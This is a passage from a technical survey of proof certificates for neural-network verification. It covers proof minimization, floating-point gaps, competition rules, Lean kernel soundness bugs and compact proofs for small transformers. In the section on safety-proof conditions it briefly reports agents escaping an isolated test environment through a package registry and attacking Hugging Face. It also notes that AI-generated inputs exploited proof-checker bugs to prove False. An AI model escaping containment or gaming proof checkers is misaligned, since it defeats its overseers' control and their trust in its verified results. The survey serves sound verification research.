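A failed leaf means the certificate is wrong, but the case may still be impossible. The researchers gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses exact arithmetic, and it proved each one impossible in under 20 seconds. Such solvers are too slow for whole networks of this size, and in later tests cvc5 did not settle a single ACAS Xu query in two hours. But at a leaf, most of the splitting is already done, so a fast, imprecise program can do most of the search and leave the few doubtful cases to a slow, exact one.

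Writing the proofs added only 5.7% to the running time on average. This figure understates the slowdown, since the researchers had turned off parts of Marabou whose steps they could not yet record. The proofs also omit the initial simplification of each query, so a mistake at that stage would go unnoticed.

### Why some certificates have to be long

The certificate for one leaf is short, but the number of leaves can double with every split. Better formats can shorten many proofs, though probably no format keeps all of them short.

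Suppose every *unsat* query had a certificate that a program could check quickly and whose length was at most polynomial in the query's size. The reduction that proves verification is NP-hard turns any 3-SAT formula with no solution into an *unsat* query about a network of similar size. The certificate for that query would therefore be a short proof that the formula has no solution.

Every question in coNP can be translated into the question of whether some 3-SAT formula has no solution. If the supposed format existed, every "yes" answer would have a short witness, so the original question would also be in NP. NP and coNP would then be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

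Short proofs may still exist for the networks engineers care about, but they have to be found case by case. The first certificates were enormous.

### Removing what a proof does not need

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, counted an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers per ACAS Xu proof, one for each leaf or lemma. Each list has an entry for each of the problem's hundreds of equations. Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 queries.

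Most of the lemmas in those lists turned out to be unnecessary, because Marabou records each lemma as soon as it finds it, before anyone can tell whether the proof will need it. The first method for removing them works backwards from each leaf. It keeps the lemmas that supplied the bounds used in the contradiction, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on, and discards the rest.

The second method uses the slack in a contradiction. In the two-unit network, the constraints led to 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false by 0.5. If a lemma had improved one of the bounds in that sum by 0.3, the proof would not need it, since the older bound would still give 1.5 ≤ 1.3. For each leaf and lemma, the method goes through the lemmas that leaf or lemma depends on, starting with the one that contributes least, and drops them as long as the contradiction or the proven bound still follows.

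The table compares average proofs before and after applying both methods. It includes only queries that Marabou could settle with every method tested.

| Networks | Lists of multipliers | Seconds to check | Seconds to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 | 266 → 295 |
| Certificates for controllers | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 → 3 | 87 → 93 |
| Handwritten-digit classifier | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | 1,278 → 1,583 |
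| Text classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 14.9 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 61 → 60 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.58 |

The digit classifier, with 1,750 ReLU units, was the largest network in the set, and its original proofs took longer to check than to find. On ACAS Xu, the backwards search alone eliminated all 57 memory failures, although 29 queries then hit the five-hour time limit. The number of *unsat* answers rose from 82 to 107. The researchers left checking the lemmas' proofs to future work, so a full check may take longer than these times suggest.

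### Learning from proofs, in a standard format

Knowing which facts a contradiction depends on can also speed up the search. Suppose the verifier has fixed ten units as on or off and reaches a contradiction that depends only on unit 4 being on and unit 9 being off. Then every other case with those two settings is also impossible, and the verifier can skip it. Solvers for problems such as 3-SAT have long used this technique, called *clause learning*.

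The verifier in *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing 3-SAT solver to track the combinations of neurons that are on and off, and Marabou to handle the arithmetic. On a single processor core, it answered *unsat* queries 2.3 to 5 times faster than Marabou alone.

PICID also writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that other kinds of solvers already use. Earlier certificates for neural networks each had their own format, which only a program by the same researchers could read. Carcara, an independent program, checks Alethe proofs in exact arithmetic.

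Before PICID writes down a leaf's multipliers, it tests whether they produce a contradiction. If they don't, it marks the step as a *hole* to show that it is unproven. In tests using 16 processor cores on four sets of problems, PICID answered *unsat* 598 times. Carcara fully confirmed 527 of these answers. In 54 cases, PICID had settled the query during the initial simplification, which produces no proof. Carcara ran out of time or memory on 12 proofs, found holes in three and rejected two.

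At least one of the flawed proofs came with a wrong answer. On a network for a control system, PICID reported *unsat*, although the unmodified Marabou reported a violation. The gap in PICID's proof showed which cases might have gone wrong, whereas the *unsat* result alone gave no sign of an error.

Producing certificates still makes verification much slower. On ACAS Xu, PICID solved 155 of the 180 queries with a limit of 90 minutes each, while the leading verifiers solve all of them in under two minutes each. Carcara fully confirmed the proofs for 98 of the 135 queries whose correct answer is *unsat*.

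Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer chose a different trade-off for their verifier, NeuralSAT. Its certificates are compact and leave out many details, which the checker fills in by repeatedly calling an optimization solver. This lets NeuralSAT keep fast methods that are hard to record step by step. But the solver uses rounded arithmetic, which is one of the things that made verifiers untrustworthy.

The PICID team compared PICID with NeuralSAT on ACAS Xu, the only set for which they could generate NeuralSAT's proofs. NeuralSAT solved all 180 queries, but its checker confirmed only 58 of its 135 *unsat* answers. Another 55 had no proof to check, and the checker ran out of time or memory on the other 22. NeuralSAT left much of the work to its checker. On the queries that every tool solved, it averaged 49 seconds to find an *unsat* answer and 731 seconds to check it, while PICID averaged 128 seconds and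 its checker, Carcara, averaged 288.

### Certificates for faster methods

PICID is slower than the leading verifiers mainly because it doesn't use bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines. In principle, a certificate could include these lines. In the two-unit network, the upper lines already show that y ≤ 1, so y ≥ 1.5 again leads to 1.5 ≤ 1, this time without any splits. The checker would need one more rule, the formula for the upper line, and would have to verify the range of each unit's input before applying it. Gokavarapu describes certificates that combine such lines using exact fractions as multipliers. But a real verifier has many such rules, at least one for every type of unit and every shortcut, and each needs its own proof format.

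In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose shrinking the network first. They use CORA, a verification tool that can remove units whose outputs barely vary. In their example, two hidden units always output 0 for the inputs in question and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. These three feed the next unit with weights 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. CORA deletes all three and adds that interval to the next unit's input instead.

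For each input, the smaller network returns a range that is guaranteed to include the original network's output. The certificate has two parts. The first proves that the ranges include the original outputs, and the second, in Marabou's format, proves that no range contains a violation. If the ranges are too wide for the second proof, the tool restores some detail to the smaller network and tries again. Fewer units should mean fewer splits and a shorter proof, but the paper contains no experiments, so the savings are unknown.

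### What the checkers leave to trust

With a certificate, the user has to trust the checker instead of the verifier, and the checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it is written in C++ and computes with floating-point numbers, which round after each operation. If a leaf's total comes out just below zero, rounding error could therefore be the reason. Still, this checker is far simpler than the search it checks, and it handled the 1,750-unit digit classifier.

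Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the proof checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version computes with exact numbers of any length. They also set out to prove that if the program accepts the multipliers for a leaf, no values within the stated bounds satisfy the equations, but at that point they had proved only some supporting facts about linear algebra. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) then presented a certified version.

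The 2023 version of the exact checker took about 150 times as long as the C++ program on the same ACAS Xu proofs, though never more than 40 minutes. It was slow partly because the researchers stored the multipliers in plain lists, which are easier to prove things about than faster data structures. Isac and colleagues know of no other formally verified checker for proofs about neural networks, but they say it is limited to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimizations that verifiers use. Its users still have to trust the compiler that turns the checker into a fast program, whatever translates the network into equations, and Imandra itself.

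Carcara sits between these two. It computes exactly and handles networks of 1,024 units, but nobody has proved it correct. For more assurance, a user can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle, an established proof assistant, and check them there.

A single proof that the verifier itself is correct would remove the need for certificates. A 2026 tool called Rocq-NN-Roll takes this approach, but according to Isac and colleagues it can handle only networks with a few units.

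All of these checkers start from a file that describes the network. If the software that wrote the file handled some operation differently from the software that runs the network, the proof doesn't cover the network being run. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining networks inside Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every proof. The same definition is used to train the network, run it and state theorems about it. An outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN can supply candidate bounds, and a checker in Lean recomputes them against that definition.

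TorchLean can define and run many more kinds of network than Marabou's format covers, including the attention layers of language models, but its verification results are much more modest. Bound propagation inside Lean proved 6 of 30 robustness queries about digit classifiers from the competition. An outside program using a stronger version of bound propagation reported 13, but in TorchLean such a result counts as established only after the Lean checker has confirmed it. On a much simpler classifier with no hidden layers, the checker certified 318 of 360 test images, at 0.03 milliseconds each.

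Lean's kernel also did not check every number behind the results on the competition queries. For speed, the test used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel cannot check. TorchLean has its own definition of that arithmetic that people can prove theorems about, but computing with it is very slow. In one experiment on a controller, a step that took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 20 minutes with this definition. The user also has to trust the Python script that converts the competition's files for Lean and any GPU code that runs the network, because neither is part of the proof.

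### Requiring proofs in the competition

The organizers of the annual verification competition hope to eventually require certificates for *unsat* answers. A tool such as ACT would then have to supply certificates for its 200 transformer results.

Today's certificates are not ready for that. PICID supports only ReLU units, and a transformer contains other operations. Certificates also take too long to produce and check within the competition's time limits, even for small networks. The limit for an ACAS Xu problem is 116 seconds, but PICID, using 16 cores, needed an average of 618 seconds for each *unsat* answer, and Carcara took another 1,014 seconds to check the proof. The organizers would also need either a common format or a separate checker for every verifier, and they would have to trust each checker. Alethe is a candidate for the common format, but the leading verifiers would first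 have to express bound propagation in it, which Isac and colleagues list as future work even for their own tool.

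## When a verified network fails on real hardware

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so its outputs can differ. Checking a proof in exact arithmetic, as Carcara does, doesn't solve this, because the proof is still about the real-number network.

A single sum shows the difference. Computers usually store numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵. Just above that, it can store only even numbers. If a program adds 1 to 10¹⁶, the result rounds back to 10¹⁶ and the 1 is lost:

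(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

If the program subtracts first, the 1 survives:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

The result depends on the number format as well as the order. With 16,777,216 in place of 10¹⁶, the first sum is 1 in double precision but 0 in 32-bit single precision.

Every unit in a network adds up weighted inputs, often hundreds of them, and programmers rarely control the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order depends on the hardware, the software libraries and even the number of inputs the network processes at once. When many processors share the work, the order can change from one run to the next.

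### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the network's exact output. They call it *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce in its environment.

Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so their bounds contain the exact result. A deployed network's output can still fall outside those bounds, because the network may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Suppose a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 10¹⁶ from left to right in double precision. No step needs rounding, so both of its bounds are 10¹⁶ + 2. A network that starts with 10¹⁶ loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 10¹⁶.

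Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on digit classifiers they had designed to behave differently in different environments. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono, and none was practically sound. The competition winner α,β-CROWN builds on β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN.

One classifier labeled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. MIPVerify, which computes in 64 bits, certified it as robust on 97 of 100 images. The other verifiers missed the fault too, including a 32-bit version of β-CROWN, which the researchers tested on a classifier that failed in 64 bits instead. On a classifier sensitive to the order of addition, four of the eight verifiers detected the fault. The researchers attributed this to luck because the methods don't guarantee detection. All eight missed the fault in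 another order-sensitive classifier, but that classifier behaved normally in every environment the researchers tried.

These results matter most to someone who verifies a network from a source they don't trust. The researchers themselves say the tampering in these classifiers is easy to spot. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so it can invalidate a proof only where the network barely satisfies the property. Szász and colleagues cite examples of this, in which changing only the order of operations made networks misclassify inputs.

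### Wrong answers in the competition

The annual competition includes some problems with known answers, which help catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 report describes one such set, SoundnessBench, in which every problem has a counterexample, often one that standard search methods are unlikely to find. An *unsat* answer there probably means that the verifier has a bug. Always answering *sat* doesn't work either, because the verifier has to supply the counterexample. SAT ReLU, the set made from 3-SAT formulas, can expose both wrong *sat* and wrong *unsat* answers, since only half of its formulas have a solution.

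Passing a test doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, and some competition entries aren't designed to be. SobolBox, which competed in both years, samples inputs and then searches near those that gave the most extreme results. If it finds no violation, it can answer *unsat*, which its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. The competition scores that answer like a proof unless another tool refutes it.

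When two tools disagree, the organizers look only at the counterexample from the tool that answered *sat*, because without certificates they have no other evidence to check. If the counterexample is valid, the *unsat* answers count as wrong; otherwise, the *sat* answer does. This rule is sensible, but it rewards guessing *unsat*. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guesses *unsat* gains points on average as long as other tools refute fewer than one in 16 of its guesses.

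Rounding complicates even this simple check. Some tools reported outputs that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, the standard program the organizers use to run the networks. The organizers now ignore the reported outputs and run each input through the network themselves.

Until 2026, they also allowed a small tolerance when checking whether a counterexample met the specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. For example, the two-unit network's output is at most 1, so a verifier can prove that it never reaches 1.00005. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that gives exactly 1 also counts as a counterexample to that claim.

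The 2026 rule has three parts:

- The input must satisfy the specification exactly.
- If the output that ONNX Runtime computes also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and every *unsat* answer to that problem is wrong.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that answered *unsat*.

The organizers fixed the software versions, but each check runs on the processor of the machine the team chose, so a counterexample close to the boundary could hold on one machine and fail on another. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule of this kind can settle such cases independently of the implementation. The reference output is itself rounded, so a verifier can be right about the exact network and still lose points. In that sense, the competition already judges verifiers by one particular deployed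 network, although most of them reason about the exact one.

### Four conditions for a safety proof

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof of safety guarantees that a deployed system is safe:

- The checker is sound, so that whatever it accepts really is a proof.
- The theory, meaning the axioms and rules that the proof uses, is consistent.
- The definitions are adequate, so that the formal specification expresses what people mean by "safe".
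- The model matches the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model can't.

The proof itself does not establish that the checker never accepts a bad proof, that the theory never proves a contradiction, that the formal text matches what people want, or that it matches what they built. The first two are also universal negative claims. People have to judge the last two by making the comparison themselves, because these are not purely mathematical questions.

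For a safety claim, the theory only needs to be consistent. Suppose it proved that a program is safe, but some run violates the specification. The violation occurs after finitely many steps, so the theory could also prove that the program is unsafe by computing those steps, which would be a contradiction. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so users have to assume it. But all proofs in the theory share this one assumption, and logicians have studied it for a century.

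Definitions can go wrong in mundane ways. Until 2026, the competition's file format for specifications had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs differed subtly in what they accepted. A new version has a formal grammar, which helps people agree on what a specification means, but they still have to decide whether it is the right one.

Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth condition with an incident from July 2026. Agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through the package registry, a server that supplied software to the environment. OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that the registry only delivered packages, but the agents could also make it send requests elsewhere. A safety proof that made the same assumption would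 have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

Rounding violates the same condition on a smaller scale. The model uses real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results, so it can produce outputs that the model can't.

### Soundness bugs in Lean's kernel

In the summer of 2026, people tested the first condition by using AI systems to search for bugs in the kernel of Lean, the proof assistant behind TorchLean. Anyone who can get the kernel to accept a proof of False can prove any statement, since everything follows from a contradiction.

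Patrick Hulin found such a bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on July 22 (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The developers already advised people to check untrusted proofs with comparator, a tool the bug didn't affect.

The next bug also got past comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

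The table lists the soundness bugs that the July to September release notes report in the kernel or in the runtime, the supporting code that the kernel runs on. *Nanoda* and *lean4lean* are independent versions of the kernel. A statement in Lean is a kind of *type*, and checking a proof of the statement means checking that the proof has that type.

| Fixed | What went wrong | Which check was safe from it |
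|---|---|---|
| July 22 | The kernel accepted some definitions with undefined variables | comparator |
| July 28 | It didn't check some parameters of nested types | nanoda |
| August 10 | It failed to recognize some types that could be statements | nanoda |
| August 10 | Names in a file could clash with the kernel's internal names | comparator |
| August 21 | Its test for equality depended on earlier questions | nanoda |
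| August 21 | It skipped a check on whether something was a statement | probably lean4lean |
| August 21 | A counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | nanoda |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three with the company's internal models and reported them. The equality bug involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. This test can miss some true equalities, so it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored its successful answers in groups. After confirming the first two equalities, it put all three expressions in one group and then accepted that a equals c. Lean reports that an OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of False.

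All three of Selsam's bugs need a deliberately constructed input, as the Lean developers emphasize in the notes for version 4.34.0. A mathematician writing ordinary proofs is very unlikely to run into them. But a user who accepts proofs from an AI system can't assume the input is ordinary, particularly if the system was trained to get proofs accepted.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof that Lean reported as correct. This time the error was in a function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel. The function's compiled code didn't match its mathematical definition. Even in a proof assistant, the code that runs can differ from the model people reason about.

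### Remedies and their costs

Running a second, independently written checker is the most direct protection against a bug in the first. The Lean project lists four kernels, the programs that check its proofs, including two written in Rust, and maintains a site where anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Running a second kernel takes more computing time, and someone has to write and maintain each one.

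A second checker may fail in the same place as the first. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the skipped check, and Lean4lean may have been exposed to the memory bug because it is written in Lean. One file can also exploit different bugs in two checkers at once, as Kumar demonstrated with the official kernel and an older version of nanoda. As alternatives, Kang and Kim mention proving the kernel correct in a further theory or keeping it small enough for people to check by hand. Checking the proof by hand is often impossible. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found at Anthropic with the AI model Claude, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean.

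A verifier can close the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic by copying the deployed computation. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and format as the network and rounds outward. The user then has to fix every detail of the environment and verify the network again after any change that affects the order, such as a new library or a different batch size. Forcing a graphics processor to use a fixed order can also slow it down.

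If the order of additions can vary, the verifier needs bounds that hold for every order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard, and they show that simple rules don't find it. For instance, adding the largest numbers first turns 10¹⁶ + 1.25 + 1.25 + 1.25 into 10¹⁶ + 6, while adding the small ones first gives 10¹⁶ + 4. They expect practically sound verification to require a prohibitive amount of computation without strong assumptions about the environment.

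That may be too pessimistic, because a verifier doesn't need the exact worst case. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a sum of n numbers, whatever the order, to about

n · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. A verifier could widen its bounds by this amount at every unit. For 1,000 terms whose sizes add up to 100, the allowance in single precision is about 0.006. For the sum at the start of this section it is almost 7, which covers both 0 and 1. The allowances build up from layer to layer, so some true properties would become impossible to prove, and the user would still have to know which format the hardware uses. But on a network with enormous weights, the bounds would become so wide that the verifier could prove almost nothing, which is the right outcome.

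Engineers can also switch the network to *fixed-point* arithmetic, in which numbers have a set number of digits after the point. Adding these numbers is the same as adding whole numbers, so the order doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the available memory. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practically sound verification. But converting a trained network to fixed point changes its weights slightly, so engineers have to test its accuracy again and verify the converted version.

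A more ambitious approach is to prove theorems about floating-point arithmetic itself. Until August 2026, Lean could compute with floating-point numbers but could prove almost nothing about them, because their definition had no logical content. Version 4.33.0 defines them with a mathematical model, and the kernel can now confirm, for example, that 0.1 + 0.2 is not equal to 0.3 in this arithmetic. The model is meant as a foundation for other people's libraries, which must supply most of the theorems a network proof would need. Computing with such definitions can also be extremely slow, as in TorchLean's 20-minute controller step. The match between the model and real hardware still rests on test cases that the developers ran.

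## A small transformer: proofs that cover the whole input set

Verifiers usually prove properties that hold over a limited region of inputs, such as the neighborhood of one image. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy guarantees for small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These guarantees cover every input the transformers can receive. The researchers first worked out how the transformers compute their answers, which is the aim of *mechanistic interpretability*, and then used that account to shorten the proofs.

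### The task and the network

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with 8,320 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers get 99.92% of inputs right.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. For inputs of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took.

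The transformer produces its answer at the last of the four positions. There, its single *attention head* gives each input number a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of number i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄))

Each number then adds to 64 output scores, one per possible answer, in proportion to its weight. The last number also adds a little to the scores without passing through the head. The model outputs the answer with the highest score.

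Gross and colleagues found that the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number, so 50 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 49. They also found that the head copies, meaning each number mainly raises its own output score. On the input 50, 40, 40, 40, the 50 gets more than 99.99% of the weight. On 50, 49, 49, 49, it gets only about 53%, and a small disturbance elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

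### Checking fewer cases

The first shorter proof relies on the fact that the head takes a weighted average. Suppose that the largest number is 50, the last is 40, and the other two are a and b. Compare the output score for 50 with the score for some wrong answer. After multiplying the difference by the sum of exponentials above, which is always positive, we get one separate term for each input number:

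f(50) + f(40) + f(a) + f(b)

The answer 50 beats the wrong answer exactly when this total is positive. Since f(a) + f(b) is at least twice the smaller of the two terms, the total is positive if it is positive both when a appears twice and when b appears twice. Checking 50, 3, 3, 40 and 50, 17, 17, 40 is therefore enough to cover the input 50, 3, 17, 40. The order of the numbers also has a small effect, so the proof assumes the least favorable order.

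Every case now contains at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the number range instead of its fourth power. This *cubic* proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average across the 151 networks.

This is weaker than proving that a network never errs. The proof shows that the network is right on 95.3% of inputs and leaves about 790,000 undecided, although an average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. When each input has four numbers, a computer could run the network on every undecided input. With 20 numbers per input, the cubic proof still guarantees correct answers on 88.4% of inputs and takes less than two minutes, but it leaves far too many inputs to check one at a time.

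Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a computation. The argument shows that a program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type, and the computation runs that program on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues ran the program in floating-point arithmetic and left the effect of rounding to future work.

### What shorter proofs give up

A proof shorter than the cubic one can't check every combination of largest, last and third number. It has to look at two of them at a time and add up the separate worst cases, which may be impossible on the same input, as with the intervals for the two-unit network. For example, suppose one part of a network adds y to the correct answer's lead and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The two always cancel, but a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for a loss of 10.

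Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. In the example, this gives exactly zero. In the actual proofs, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

They tried 102 proof strategies in all. The table gives averages for six of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
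| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified direct contribution | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic with both simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The simplified proofs replace a large table of numbers with its dominant pattern and a bound on the error. For the attention scores, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The simplifications save nothing at this size, partly because the researchers found no shorter way to check the copying step.

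The choice of error bound greatly affects the guarantee, which fell from 63.3% to 0.0003% with a standard bound on the error in the direct contribution. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks whose attention scores came closer to the single pattern. A proof's quality can therefore indicate how well someone understands a network, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose.

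### Small errors that add up

The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. Replacing the whole table with its dominant pattern causes only a small error. But simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the accuracy guarantee useless. Multiplying out the matrices avoids this but makes the proof longer.

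Gross and colleagues call these leftover errors *structureless* and see them as a key obstacle to short proofs. In practice, such errors mostly cancel, but nobody has a short explanation of why. For example, 10,000 errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to around 1, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum as large as 100.

Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the bound

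error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + δ

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and δ is the error that the layer itself adds. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers.

That paper is an attempt to automate the proofs, which people had written by hand for each model and task. The method starts from a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers with one list of features. The researchers tested the method on language models that write simple stories, mainly one with 33 million parameters. They obtained meaningful bounds within a single layer, but the bounds for a whole model were worthless.

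### Other tasks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to test competing explanations of networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The networks have one hidden layer and are not transformers. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 inputs. Two earlier papers had given conflicting accounts of how such networks work, and neither account led to a useful guarantee that took less computation than brute force.

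Wu and colleagues proposed an account that combines elements of both. They used it to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, with a check that ran three times faster than brute force. The checking program builds an idealized network from the account and bounds how far the real network can deviate from it. A wrong account can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. According to Wu and colleagues, a related paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), found that the ReLU units in networks trained on clock arithmetic approximate an integral, and used this to bound the networks' error in linear time.

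Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, present an algorithm that takes a fixed piece of text and tries to prove that no further text up to a certain length can change the transformer's output. They tested it on a one-layer transformer.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checks a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that chooses the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Each task has only 128 inputs, so running them all shows whether the answers are right. A solver also proved that the answers stay the same under every small change to the numbers just before the output.

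Somani then tried a model the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Searches for a small part of the model that always chose correctly found only parts that were nearly right. The eventual proof concerns a rebuilt model in which a short program that can be checked by hand replaces the relevant attention head. The proof covers 1,280 specific prompts, and a solver found a failure outside that set.

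### Local proofs for larger language models

The proofs that cover every possible input to a transformer with attention are for networks of roughly 8,000 parameters. GPT-2 small has about 15,000 times as many, and for models of its size, researchers have mostly proved local properties of individual parts.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had both identified as detecting repeated words. They tested whether each head would keep giving the most weight to the same word under any small change to the numbers that represent the input. For the smallest changes they tested, they proved this for one head on all 60 prompts and for the other on only one prompt.

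Their results for deeper layers, including those for a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, rely on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not strict proofs. By the researchers' calibration, even changes several times larger than those in the two-head comparison go only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different word, so the proofs don't cover any other sentence a user could type.

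Larger regions are difficult partly because each attention score multiplies numbers from the current word by numbers from another word. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that if both can vary, finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard, even with only two words. If the current word is fixed, a computer can find the exact worst case efficiently.

Ataei also shows that bound propagation loses accuracy on attention because, like the sub-cubic proofs, it adds up a separate worst case for each operation. A method that treats the operations together gave tighter bounds on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

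Better verification methods can't prove a property that is false. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. They also proved limits on how far the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret parts of a language model can differ from the original. Verifiers can't yet handle the full model, so Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately, starting from activity that altered sentences had produced there.

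A verifier can handle much larger models if it fixes the prompt and considers all possible responses. A language model gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words and fragments. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the responses from the most likely downward and runs an automated check on each complete one. If responses with a total probability of 0.90 have passed and 0.02 have failed, the probability of passing is between 0.90 and 0.98.

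Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The bounds hold with certainty, but each covers only one prompt and one automated definition of a bad response. They also can't prove that a bad response never occurs, because in exact arithmetic the usual formula gives every next word a probability above zero. If the model picks words at random according to these probabilities, every possible response has some chance of appearing. Proving that a response never appears then requires something that blocks it, such as a filter.

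### Estimates without a guarantee

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable in the long run. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that the standard of proof is too strict. A proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts of a network, including accidental ones, and proving that a pattern is absent is often very hard.

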